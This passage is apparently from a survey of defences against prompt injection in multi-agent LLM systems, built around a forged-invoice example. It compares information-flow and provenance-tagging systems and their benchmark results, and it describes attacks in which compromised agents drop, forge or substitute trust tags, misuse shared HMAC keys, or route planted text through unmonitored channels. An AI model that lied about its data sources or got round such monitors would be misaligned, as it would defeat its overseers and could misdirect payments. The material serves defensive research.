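Ordinary software can follow each value through a calculation, but a language model draws on its whole context, so the cautious assumption is that everything in the context influenced the output. Under that assumption, once an agent has opened an e-mail, every value it writes is labeled untrusted, even an account number that the user typed. Researchers call this label creep. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

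Dividing the work among agents can limit the spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss of utility. The invoice system already withholds `pay_invoice` from the agent that reads e-mail, but the paying agent still receives values from e-mail.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, brought information-flow control to language-model agents. Both use a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work without reading untrusted text and a second model reads that text but has no tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context allows more flexible control.

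CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that its planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice task, the program might look like this:

```python
email = read_latest_invoice()
details = ask_reader("Extract the account, amount and memo", email)
pay_invoice(details.account, details.amount, details.memo)
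```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It sends the e-mail to the reading model and stores the model's answer with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in the e-mail cannot add a step, because the program already exists, but it can change `details.account`. Separating the two models therefore doesn't prevent tool-argument injection by itself. The policy has to refuse an account number whose record leads back to the e-mail. Nikolaou and colleagues give such a rule for money transfers:

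call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)

Under this rule, a program that sends money may not take either the recipient or the amount from an untrusted source. Their extension to CaMeL checks rules like this against the whole program before any tool runs, so it could reject the invoice program without opening the inbox.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a later call, and ordinary code fills in the value. The planner can also query an isolated model about the hidden text and limit the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options, much like the restricted handoff that Jacob and colleagues tested.

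Hiding the data recovers some of the lost utility. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the percentages of AgentDojo tasks completed were:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero against the basic agent and from 21 to zero against FIDES. However, the experimenters marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack targets. These are close to oracle labels, since a company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker can reach.

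The zeros also reveal little about forged account numbers, because the policies in this test did not check tool arguments. They mainly checked whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to make a call. FIDES can enforce stricter policies, and the choice determines what happens to an invoice:

| What must be trusted | Genuine invoice, account taken from the e-mail | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
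| Only the decision to pay | Paid | Paid to the attacker |
| The decision and the account | Blocked | Blocked |
| The decision and all arguments | Blocked | Blocked |

When the account number comes from a trusted register, the second policy is more useful than the third because it still allows the memo to come from the e-mail.

FIDES also handles part of the false-merger attack, in which an e-mail leads the agents to pay the wrong registered supplier. A tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so if the supplier's name came from the e-mail, the account number that the register returns is also labelled untrusted.

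Even a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted e-mail can affect which supplier gets paid. Suppose the planner asks whether the e-mail reports a merger, and the policy accepts the answer because it carries so little information. The planner can then use that answer to choose the small supplier itself. *SPA* (2026) closes this gap by labelling the conditions in a plan as well as its values. Every step that runs only because of an untrusted answer inherits the answer's restrictions, so the payment would count as untrusted even if all its arguments came from the register.

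### PACT's rules for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, build a system around the differences between arguments. They call it PACT, for Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts. Each tool has a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles:

| Role | Examples | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, web address, file path | At least USER |
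| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or at least USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | May be EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Record ID, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Overwrite setting, test mode | Cautious default |

The capitalised words are levels of trust, in the order

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

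TRUSTED covers constants from the agent's own software, and USER covers values in the user's request. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools. EXTERNAL covers e-mails, web pages, retrieved files and answers from outside services.

Each value v carries a provenance tag with three parts:

π(v) = ⟨O, τ, B⟩

O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its level of trust, and B is a set of obligations that remain unmet, such as a requirement that somebody confirm the value. When two values combine, PACT keeps all the sources and obligations but only the lower level of trust:

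merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

If the user mentions a £50 credit and the e-mail contains a request for £450, the £400 difference has both the user and the e-mail as sources, and its trust level is EXTERNAL.

Before a tool runs, PACT checks each argument against three conditions:

τ(v) ≥ τ_min

O(v) ∩ F = ∅

B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

The first requires the value to reach the argument's minimum level of trust. The second rules out any source on the argument's forbidden list, F. The third requires all obligations to be met, both those attached to the value and those the argument imposes, R. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the whole call.

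Suppose the user asks the agents to pay this week's invoices, and all the details come from e-mail:

| Argument | Role | Trust in the value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payee_account` | Target | EXTERNAL, below USER | Fails |
| `memo` | Content | EXTERNAL, which the role permits | Passes |
| `amount` | The company must decide | EXTERNAL | Fails if the company requires USER |

The system may therefore use the e-mail to fill in the memo but not to choose the account. Amounts don't fit neatly into any of the six roles. Requiring the user to type each amount would defeat the purpose of automation, so a company might accept the e-mail's figure and rely on a spending limit.

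The list of sources matters because an intermediate tool can make a value look safer than it is. When a tool summarises a web page, the summary might get the trust level TOOL_OUTPUT. The page stays on the list, so a check that bars web pages as a source for an argument will still reject the summary. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack with this list but only 80% without it.

### When the right account number comes from an e-mail

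PACT blocks the forged account number, but it also blocks the genuine one. If both arrive by e-mail, they have identical tags:

⟨{supplier e-mail}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩

No rule based only on these tags can accept one and reject the other. Telling them apart requires a fact that the attacker doesn't control.

In PACT, this fact can come from a certificate, which allows a specific exception. It names the check that failed, the trusted procedure that has dealt with it, the roles in which the value may now appear, and the highest level of trust it can receive. For an invoice, the procedure could look up the supplier in a protected register and compare account numbers. If they match, the tag becomes

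⟨{supplier e-mail, register check}, USER, ∅⟩

The e-mail stays in the record. The certificate is valid only for the target role, so nobody can reuse it to pass off the same text as a command. A forged number gets no certificate because it doesn't match the register.

The system tells the two numbers apart by checking them against the register, and the tags ensure that no payment skips this check. A new supplier has no entry, so a person must confirm the account in some other way. The procedure must also compare the number with the right supplier's entry, because the false-merger attack succeeds if it only checks that the account is somewhere in the register. The system must separately check the request to confirm that the user asked to pay that supplier.

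A fixed ranking of sources can also be too crude. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes information that influences a decision from evidence that justifies it, and the same e-mail can be either, depending on the task. If the user writes "use the address in Bob's e-mail", the e-mail is the right source for the address.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a system called AuthorityFlow in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' descriptions, then decides which sources may settle which facts. The system fixes these permissions before it examines any argument, so that text in an e-mail cannot change them. It then traces each argument to its evidence and checks whether the evidence supports the value and whether that source may settle that fact in this task. The call runs only if both checks pass.

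Wang and colleagues tested attacks that changed only an argument and left the requested action alone. They built 144 cases on AgentDojo, each with a clean and an attacked version. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
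| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair of blocked values | 9.0% | 84.7% | 58.3% |

AuthorityFlow let through 13 attacks to CaMeL's one, but it completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. When the researchers gave each source a fixed level of trust instead of one that depended on the task, AuthorityFlow's completion rate fell from 82.6% to 59.7%, while the number of successful attacks changed little. A good part of AuthorityFlow's utility therefore comes from judging sources task by task.

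That judgment is also its weak point, because a language model makes it. Using Llama-3.3-70B instead of Qwen for the checks raised the attack success rate to 24.3%. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter protected records. If the user says "pay the account shown on the invoice" and the attacker has forged the invoice, the attacker's account number has both the required support and permission.

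### How well PACT works with perfect and imperfect tags

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT with oracle labels, which gave it the correct role and source for every value. Across 17 scenarios, PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and stopped all eight attacks. The researchers' version of CaMeL also stopped every attack but blocked six legitimate calls. Their version of FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks.

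Separate rules for each argument can help a monitor distinguish safe calls from unsafe ones. For example, in one call to `send_email(recipient, body)`, the user supplies the recipient and a web page supplies the body. In another, the page supplies both. A monitor that checks only whether a call contains outside data must treat the two alike, so it either wrongly blocks the first or wrongly allows the second.

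This argument doesn't apply to CaMeL and FIDES as their designers describe them. CaMeL's policies receive a separate record for each argument, and Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but permits an untrusted message. For the 17 scenarios, Fan and colleagues rebuilt only the two systems' enforcement rules, and the rebuilt rules judged each call as a whole. The comparison supports checking arguments separately, but it doesn't show that PACT was the first system able to do so.

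For a more realistic test, the researchers ran all 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals from AgentDojo. Software now had to work out the roles and sources itself. In what Fan and colleagues call their three strongest models, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
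| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, but PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher. PACT's rate was still 4 to 13 points lower than with no defence.

The security gain is harder to judge because the undefended models already resisted most attacks. The percentages are consistent with 27 attacks per model. If so, PACT stopped one more attack than no defence did for two of the models and three more for the third. Even a perfect score would not rule out some weakness, because if each attack independently had a 10% chance of succeeding, all 27 would still fail about 6% of the time. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

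The larger problem is assigning the tags correctly. The software assigns each argument a role based on its name, type and description, so an argument called "account" is tagged as a target. It finds a value's source by searching the user's request and earlier tool results for an exact match, then for simple transformations of the value. A language model classifies the rest. On 20 real MCP tools, this process got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right.

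When there is uncertainty about an authority-bearing argument, the software assigns it a low level of trust, so the worst result is a blocked legitimate call. In simulations where 10% of roles were randomly wrong, PACT still stopped 94.5% of attacks and completed 95.5% of tasks. Systematic errors did more damage, with the share of attacks stopped falling to 40% when every target was mislabelled as content. Fan and colleagues consider too much trust in a tool's output the most dangerous error, because later checks then rely on the wrong tag.

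A company with only a few tools can avoid much of this by writing the contracts by hand. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then stopped all 13 attacks and blocked none of the 267 legitimate calls. Nearly all the checks (99%) took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

PACT doesn't cover harmful text in a permitted content argument, so private details in a payment memo would pass. It also doesn't stop an agent from choosing a dangerous tool and filling in only trusted values.

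### Tracing influence after the run

Cautious labels record that an e-mail could have influenced a value, but not whether it did. Better estimates of actual influence would reduce label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, with an agent running on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. An integrity policy using the remaining labels still stopped every attack call.

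NeuroTaint, the tracker that Cai and colleagues developed for paraphrased and implicit influence, goes further but works only on the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did, and saves the tags along with anything that goes into long-term memory. For each sensitive call, it then looks for signs of earlier outside text in the arguments:

1. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the text when the agent first read it.
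2. It looks for shared strings of characters.
3. It compares meanings, using numerical representations of the texts.
4. It repeats that comparison with short sections of the source, in case a long page hides one relevant paragraph.

If none of these finds a link, NeuroTaint runs the counterfactual test described earlier. It doesn't rerun the agent, so the result is only a language model's prediction of what the agent would do.

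Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. It missed ten cases because repeated rewording or storage in memory had made the text less similar to its source. In the other three misses, the text had changed the agent's decision without leaving a clear trace in the arguments. Most false alarms came from outputs that covered the same topic as the source, or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

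FIDES scored only 0.522 in the same test, with 106 false alarms and 92 misses. The false alarms occurred partly because FIDES is meant to be cautious about possible influence, while the test counts only actual influence. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks than a weakness in information-flow control.

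Looser matching can add false links between account numbers. NeuroTaint's second check reports a link when the shared characters make up at least 15% of the shorter text. A British international account number has 22 characters, so four shared characters are enough, and two such numbers from the same bank share a four-letter bank code. The tracker could therefore link a genuine number from the register to an e-mail that mentions a different account at that bank. An exact comparison, after removing spaces, is more suitable for account numbers.

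NeuroTaint's analysis adds about a quarter of a second for each unit of the run. The analysis comes too late to stop a payment, as did the audit that Laws and colleagues tested.

### Checking sources against past behaviour

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, judge each action before it runs. Their system requires the agent to state the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or invented the value. Three checks follow:

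- A classifier compares the call with patterns from earlier runs, such as the order of the tools and the sources of the arguments. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on as unclear.
- For unclear calls, a list of values from earlier legitimate runs is consulted by ordinary code, which allows the call if its sensitive values are familiar or verifiably come from a trusted source.
- A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request and short extracts from the sources.

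An agent under an attacker's influence might lie about its sources or get them wrong. Agent-Sentry therefore searches the original texts for the values. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the number appears in an e-mail, this counts against the call. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such searches reduce but don't eliminate reliance on what the agent reports. In a system with two agents, the reading agent's record of sources would also have to reach the paying agent unchanged.

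The results depend heavily on whether the test resembles the earlier runs:

| Test | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, larger benchmark, using new runs | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Original tasks from AgentDojo and a related suite, after training only on the larger benchmark | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original tasks, with hand-designed patterns tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
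| Original tasks, with hand-designed patterns tested on the runs used to build them | 95.1% | 94.3% |

Sequeira and colleagues report the last row in their abstract, but the third row is a better guide to performance on new requests. They also ran CaMeL on the original tasks, where it blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31% of legitimate tasks and took about 27 seconds per run, compared with about 4 to 5 seconds for Agent-Sentry. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists delay as a practical limit of CaMeL, along with the growing number of policies a company has to maintain.

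The drop to 64.4% matters for invoices. In the larger benchmark, users usually state at least one sensitive value themselves, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, they tend to make requests like "read the file and pay the bill", so the account, amount and reference all come from the file. A classifier trained on the first kind of request can mistake a legitimate payment of the second kind for an attack.

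Sequeira and colleagues work through a nearly identical case. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains a new account number. The classifier marks the call as unclear because the number comes from an untrusted source and isn't on the list. The language model then checks where the number appears in the file. It should accept a number from an ordinary line of the bill and reject one from a sentence that tells the agent to use a different account. The researchers concede that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real and has the attacker's number in the usual place.

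## Do provenance tags survive a handoff between agents?

A provenance tag protects a payment only if it is still attached to the right value when the paying agent proposes the call. In the invoice system, the tag has to cross the same handoff as the account number, and it can fail there in three ways:

| Failure | What reaches the check before payment | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped tag | A value without a tag | The reading agent passes on the account number but not the fact that it came from an e-mail |
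| Forged tag | A value with a false tag | An agent marks the attacker's number as one the user typed |
| Substituted tag | A genuine tag from something unrelated | An agent justifies the payment with the tag of a harmless internal setting and leaves out the e-mail that prompted it |

Common protocols offer little help. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Safe* that the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for messages between agents, lets an agent sign its public description but defines no fields to protect message integrity.

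### Dropped tags

The simplest design relies on each agent to copy the tag into its output. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on chains of five agents with no attacker. Each agent received a claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these in a structured record. When the same model filled all five positions, 84–94% of outputs at each stage kept the record complete, averaged over five small open models. If the losses at each stage were independent, only about 60% of claims would reach the end of the chain with a complete record.

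In a chain of five different models, four kept the provenance record in at least 99.6% of outputs, but Mistral 7B, which was fourth in the chain, kept it in only 64.6%. The order of the models was fixed, so the lower rate could be due to the model or its position.

Summaries are even riskier. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied remarks that limit how the next agent may use a fact, such as "for the scheduler only" or "not confirmed". When handoffs were limited to 25 words, three models left out 25–39% of these remarks, but none of the facts that the next agent needed. Labelling the remarks as instructions instead of context made little difference. Most of the remarks concerned privacy, not origin, but "account number from the supplier's e-mail, not confirmed" is the same kind of remark and would be just as easy to cut.

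It is safer to have ordinary code, rather than the agents, copy the tags. *SafeFlow* (2026) does this by passing labels along every link between agents, whatever the agents write. The check before payment must also treat a missing tag as a failure. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) makes the same point about signatures, which give no protection if an intermediary can remove them unnoticed.

### Forged tags

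An attacker can fake a tag written in ordinary text. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested written warnings that a message came from an untrusted outside agent. A strong warning made the receiving agents much less likely to carry out a malicious request. A forged header that presented the message as the user's own made the warning less effective overall, though not in every agent program.

A cryptographic signature makes forgery much harder, but only if the wrong party cannot sign. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a system that passes a medical reimbursement request from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. To protect the record of what the patient had authorised, they used an HMAC, a short code calculated from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the code,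 but nobody can produce a valid one without it. The system rejected 14 of 15 test attacks, failing only in an isolated test where an agent widened the permissions it passed on.

The researchers then made the hospital's agent malicious. The agent held the shared key because it had to add its own step to the record. It changed the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000 and recalculated the HMAC, and the altered record passed every check. A valid HMAC shows only that somebody with the key produced the record. A reading agent with such a key could therefore tag the attacker's account number as coming from the user.

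One solution is a public-key signature, which others can check but only the originator can produce. Another is to keep the key away from the agents. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages that carry proof of earlier tool calls, does this by running the signer as a different user, on a different machine or in a separate trust domain from the agents.

### How a separate record of sources works

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, keep both the signing key and the record of sources outside the agents. Ordinary code, which we call the mediator, handles every tool call and every message between agents. The attack in their tests is text concealed in the logo of an e-mail signature, but the defence ignores both the wording and the hiding place. It works as follows:

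1. When a tool returns a result, the mediator labels it trusted or untrusted. The result is untrusted if the tool is on a list of risky tools or if any of its inputs was untrusted.
2. The mediator signs a record of the result with a key that no agent holds.
3. It stores the record and gives the agent only a handle, which the agent must use to refer to the result in later calls.
4. If the result is untrusted, the mediator adds it to a list of untrusted material in that agent's context. When the agent sends a message, the mediator copies the entry to the recipient's list.
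5. Before a critical call, such as a payment, the mediator looks up the handles and follows their dependencies back to the original sources. It blocks the call if a signature is wrong, a dependency is missing or any source is untrusted.
6. It also blocks the call if the agent's context contains untrusted material that nobody has cleared.

The signature in the second step is

σ = HMACₖ(p ‖ t ‖ τ ‖ π ‖ δ)

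where k is the secret key, p the result, t the tool, τ the trust label, π a note of the origin and δ the list of earlier results that this one depends on. The symbol ‖ joins the fields together. If anybody changes one of them, the signature no longer matches.

The agents choose which handles to present but cannot edit the record that the mediator uses to judge them. Handles can also keep secrets out of the agents' software, as in *SecureClaw* (2026), which gives agents handles in place of secret values.

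In the invoice system, the company would add its inbox tool to the list of risky tools. Yocam and colleagues list only tools that decode hidden or encoded content, so their system as tested would trust the text of an ordinary e-mail. With the inbox tool on the list, the forged account number would fail at step 5 because it depends on an e-mail.

Step 6 deals with the false-merger attack. The account number may come from the register with a genuine trusted tag, but the attacker's e-mail is on the reading agent's list, and the handoff copies that entry to the paying agent's list. The mediator therefore blocks the payment. Like PACT without a certificate, it would also block payment of a genuine invoice.

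### Why the system needs both signatures and a record

Yocam and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tried three attacks. In the direct attack, planted text prompts a critical call, and the agents pass on the text's tag unchanged. In the substitution attack, planted text prompts a compromised agent to call a tool that exports secrets. The agent omits that text and instead presents a genuine trusted tag from a tool that reads configuration settings. In the forgery attack, an agent changes a tag's label to "trusted" and sends the tag to a checker in another trust domain. The checker can't see the mediator's record.

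| System | Direct attack | Substituted tag | Forged tag sent to another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without labels on risky output | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Without signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Without the mediator's record | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Without a check before the call | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Signatures make no difference to the first two attacks because the mediator checks its own record. They matter when the tag reaches a checker that has no such record and must rely on the tag. Signatures cannot replace the record, however, because a tag can be authentic and still not fully explain the call.

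The signature covers both the value and its label, so an agent cannot move a trusted tag onto a different account number. Substitution gets around this by using a trusted value with its own tag and concealing why the agent made the call. *RAILS* (2026), which presents a system for checking transactions between agents, describes a similar attack in which somebody reuses a genuinely signed item in a context its signature does not cover. Its remedy is to tie each signature to a particular obligation. For an invoice, the signed record could include the payment request's number, so that an approval for one payment would not work for another.

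The experiment leaves out one combination, a substituted tag sent to another domain. The remote checker would find a valid signature and have no record of the omitted text, so the attack should succeed. To prevent this, a company that sends payments through a partner's agents would have to share the relevant part of its record or make the final decision itself.

### Test results and false blocks

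The main test used 24 attacks, which combined three hiding methods with eight ways of wording or disguising the text:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Scanner for patterns of text | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Source tracking without signatures | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Complete system | 0 of 24 | 0% |

The scanners failed when the attack used harmless-looking words, encoded text or look-alike characters. Wording does not affect source tracking. But the simpler tracker also scored 0%, so this test shows the value of tracking sources, not of signatures or the separate record. The evidence for those is in the previous table, whose results follow from fixed rules and are not measured rates.

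The agents ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, so the 100% can't be used to estimate how often a current model would obey such text. Yocam and colleagues also chose the attacks themselves, to defeat text scanners, and used only one logo. They have not tested the system in a working e-mail product.

The evidence on ordinary work is more limited because the researchers ran only three legitimate tasks. The system wrongly blocked one, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The researchers then added audited exceptions, in which a person or a policy clears a particular value and the mediator logs the decision. All three tasks then succeeded, so the reported rise from 67% to 100% reflects a single task. An attack based on the same kind of output still failed because the attacker could not grant an exception.

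For the invoice company, almost every payment would need an exception. An automatic check against the supplier register could grant most of them, much like the certificates in PACT. But the exceptions would have to be narrow, because the system labels each tool result as a whole and cannot mark the account number in an e-mail as trusted and the sentence after it as untrusted.

Speed is not an obstacle, since signing and checking one record takes about 17 microseconds and following a chain of 100 dependencies takes less than a millisecond.

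### What the mediator cannot see

The guarantee depends on the list of risky tools. When Yocam and colleagues left a decoding tool off the list, the system treated its output as trusted and the attack succeeded. Adding a harmless tool to the list caused the system to block a legitimate call.

The defence also depends on every message passing through the mediator. In one experiment, an agent decoded planted text and sent it to a second agent. When the message went through the mediator, the second agent's critical call failed. If the first agent paraphrases the text and sends it through another channel, the mediator has nothing to record, and the defence does not cover the call. Signatures cannot help, because they protect only existing records.

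Such a channel can be as ordinary as a shared spreadsheet. The reading agent might write "new bank details" there, and the paying agent then opens the file directly. Long-term memory could be another such channel, but signing memory alone is not enough. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that signs every memory record and rejects unsigned ones, and warns that an attacker can still deliver the same false content as a tool's output.

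Yocam and colleagues suggest treating everything an agent writes as untrusted once its context contains untrusted material. This would catch paraphrases that stay within the system, but it is the same cautious rule that causes label creep. Their defence also protects only actions, so planted text could still distort a summary that a person reads before deciding to pay.

### Signing information that is already wrong

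A signature preserves whatever the system signed. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker acts before the system signs. In their tests, an orchestrator reads a user's request, quotes each requirement exactly and pairs it with a condition that code can check. Code signs this list, other agents reach a decision, and code then compares the decision with the list. The tasks cover computer access, financial approvals and setting up new suppliers.

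In one attack, a relay altered a requirement before passing it to the other agents. With Qwen3-8B and an unsigned list of requirements, the system made a decision that violated the user's requirements in 79% of runs. With a signed list, it never did, because it detected the change and almost always refused to act. When a language model instead checked decisions against the altered message, 52–94% of runs under the same attack still ended in a violation, depending on the model.

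The other attack added one line to the request before the orchestrator extracted the requirements. Signatures did not prevent the damage:

| Model | Violations with a signed list, no attack | Violations with a signed list, after the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every violation under this attack, the list was already wrong when the system signed it, so the signature protected the attacker's version from further changes.

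The researchers also designed checks to run before signing, such as whether the list covers every obligation in the request. When applied to the recorded runs, the checks stopped all the violations that followed the added line, but they also refused 11–46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. The researchers had designed the checks partly around the attacks' fixed wording, so a new attack might get past them.

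The attack altered the user's requirements, but the same problem arises when the reading agent has already accepted a forged account number from an e-mail. The system can safely sign a statement that the number appeared in that e-mail, but not that it is the supplier's account.

### Who can approve a false claim?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three relationships that a diagram of connected agents tends to mix up:

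| Structure | What it records | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication graph | Which agents can send messages to which | The reading agent can write to the paying agent |
| Authorisation graph | Which groups of signers can approve an action | Any two of three finance managers can approve a payment |
| Execution graph | Which agents can request an action, and whether the tool checks the approval | The paying agent can call `pay_invoice`, which checks the signatures |

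An agent that delivers an approval need not have the right to sign it, and an agent that can request a payment need not have the right to approve it. The tool accepts an approval π for an action x if

Verifyₓ(π) = Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (Q ⊆ S(π) for some Q in 𝒬ₓ)

Bind checks that the signatures cover this claim and action, and Fresh checks that they have not expired. S(π) is the set of people or services that signed, so two signatures from the same signer count once. 𝒬ₓ contains every group entitled to approve the action.

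The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is the number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim approved. It is one if a single manager can approve a payment, and two if any two of three managers must sign.

Requiring two signatures protects against false claims only if the signers have separate keys and honest signers do not approve unsupported false claims. Language-model agents could easily break the second condition. If two agents read the same forged e-mail and sign its account number in good faith, the attacker gets two signatures without compromising either key. A second signature adds the most protection when its signer uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

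### Does the route matter, or what happens to the message?

Zhu and colleagues used tasks in which a hidden official record shows whether an approval is real. The agent that requests the action sees only a claim, which may be false. In one experiment with four models and 120 tasks, they varied the claim's route but kept the final message identical. None of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, which they defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

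In a second experiment, the agents along the route could rewrite the message. The figures below compare two routes, A and D, on the same 30 tasks under one approval policy. They show the rate of executed actions with a false approval on route D, minus the rate on route A, in percentage points:

| Model | Identical final message | Relays can rewrite it | Rewriting, repeated in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
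| GPT-5.4 | 0 | −33.3 | −40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |

The route made a large difference for two models, but only when relays could change the text. The two routes differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the figures which feature of route D helped. No large effect appeared in more than two models. For the invoice system, this suggests controlling what the reading agent can change before considering how the agents are connected.

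### Requests and payments are different outcomes

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the models claims with invalid approvals. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of these trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool could not execute any of these requests because fixed code rejected every invalid approval. Success rates can therefore differ greatly depending on whether a test counts requested or executed actions.

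Showing the tag to a model is a poor replacement for checking it in code. When a claim came with a verified sender, the rate at which Nemotron requested the action fell from 50% to zero for false approvals, but also from 57% to zero for genuine ones. Metadata that gave no authority raised both rates to 83%. With false approvals, Llama requested the action about 98% of the time and Claude never did, whether or not the sender was verified.

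Valid credentials can also make models more trusting without making them more accurate. In an earlier test, a signed delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron 33–42 percentage points more likely to request an action whose approval was false. The increase was similar when the approval was genuine. The models saw the same claim in both cases, so they could not tell them apart.

The tool's check is limited in the same way, since it can verify who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true. When an attacker controlled enough signers, Llama requested the action every time, and the tool carried it out. With too few signers, neither happened. Llama's responses may not be typical, because it was the only model to pass the experiment's entry tests, which partly depended on how a model behaved, but the tool's responses follow directly from its rules.

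A true claim can also become false after somebody signs it, which is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *PCM* treats its signed records as proof that a call happened, not that the result remains true, so the payment tool would still have to look up the supplier's current account.

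## Can an argument be checked against what the user asked for?

Even if a provenance tag survives every handoff, it does not show whether the user wanted the value. Suppose a user asks the agents to pay supplier SUP-0138 for invoice 2217, and the paying agent proposes to pay SUP-0207. Both identifiers come from the company's own register, so a check on sources would accept the payment even though the user named a different supplier.

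Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value trusted but unauthorised. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. This can happen without an attacker, for instance if the directory is out of date. The false-merger attack also produces such a value.

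### How IntentFlow tests a call

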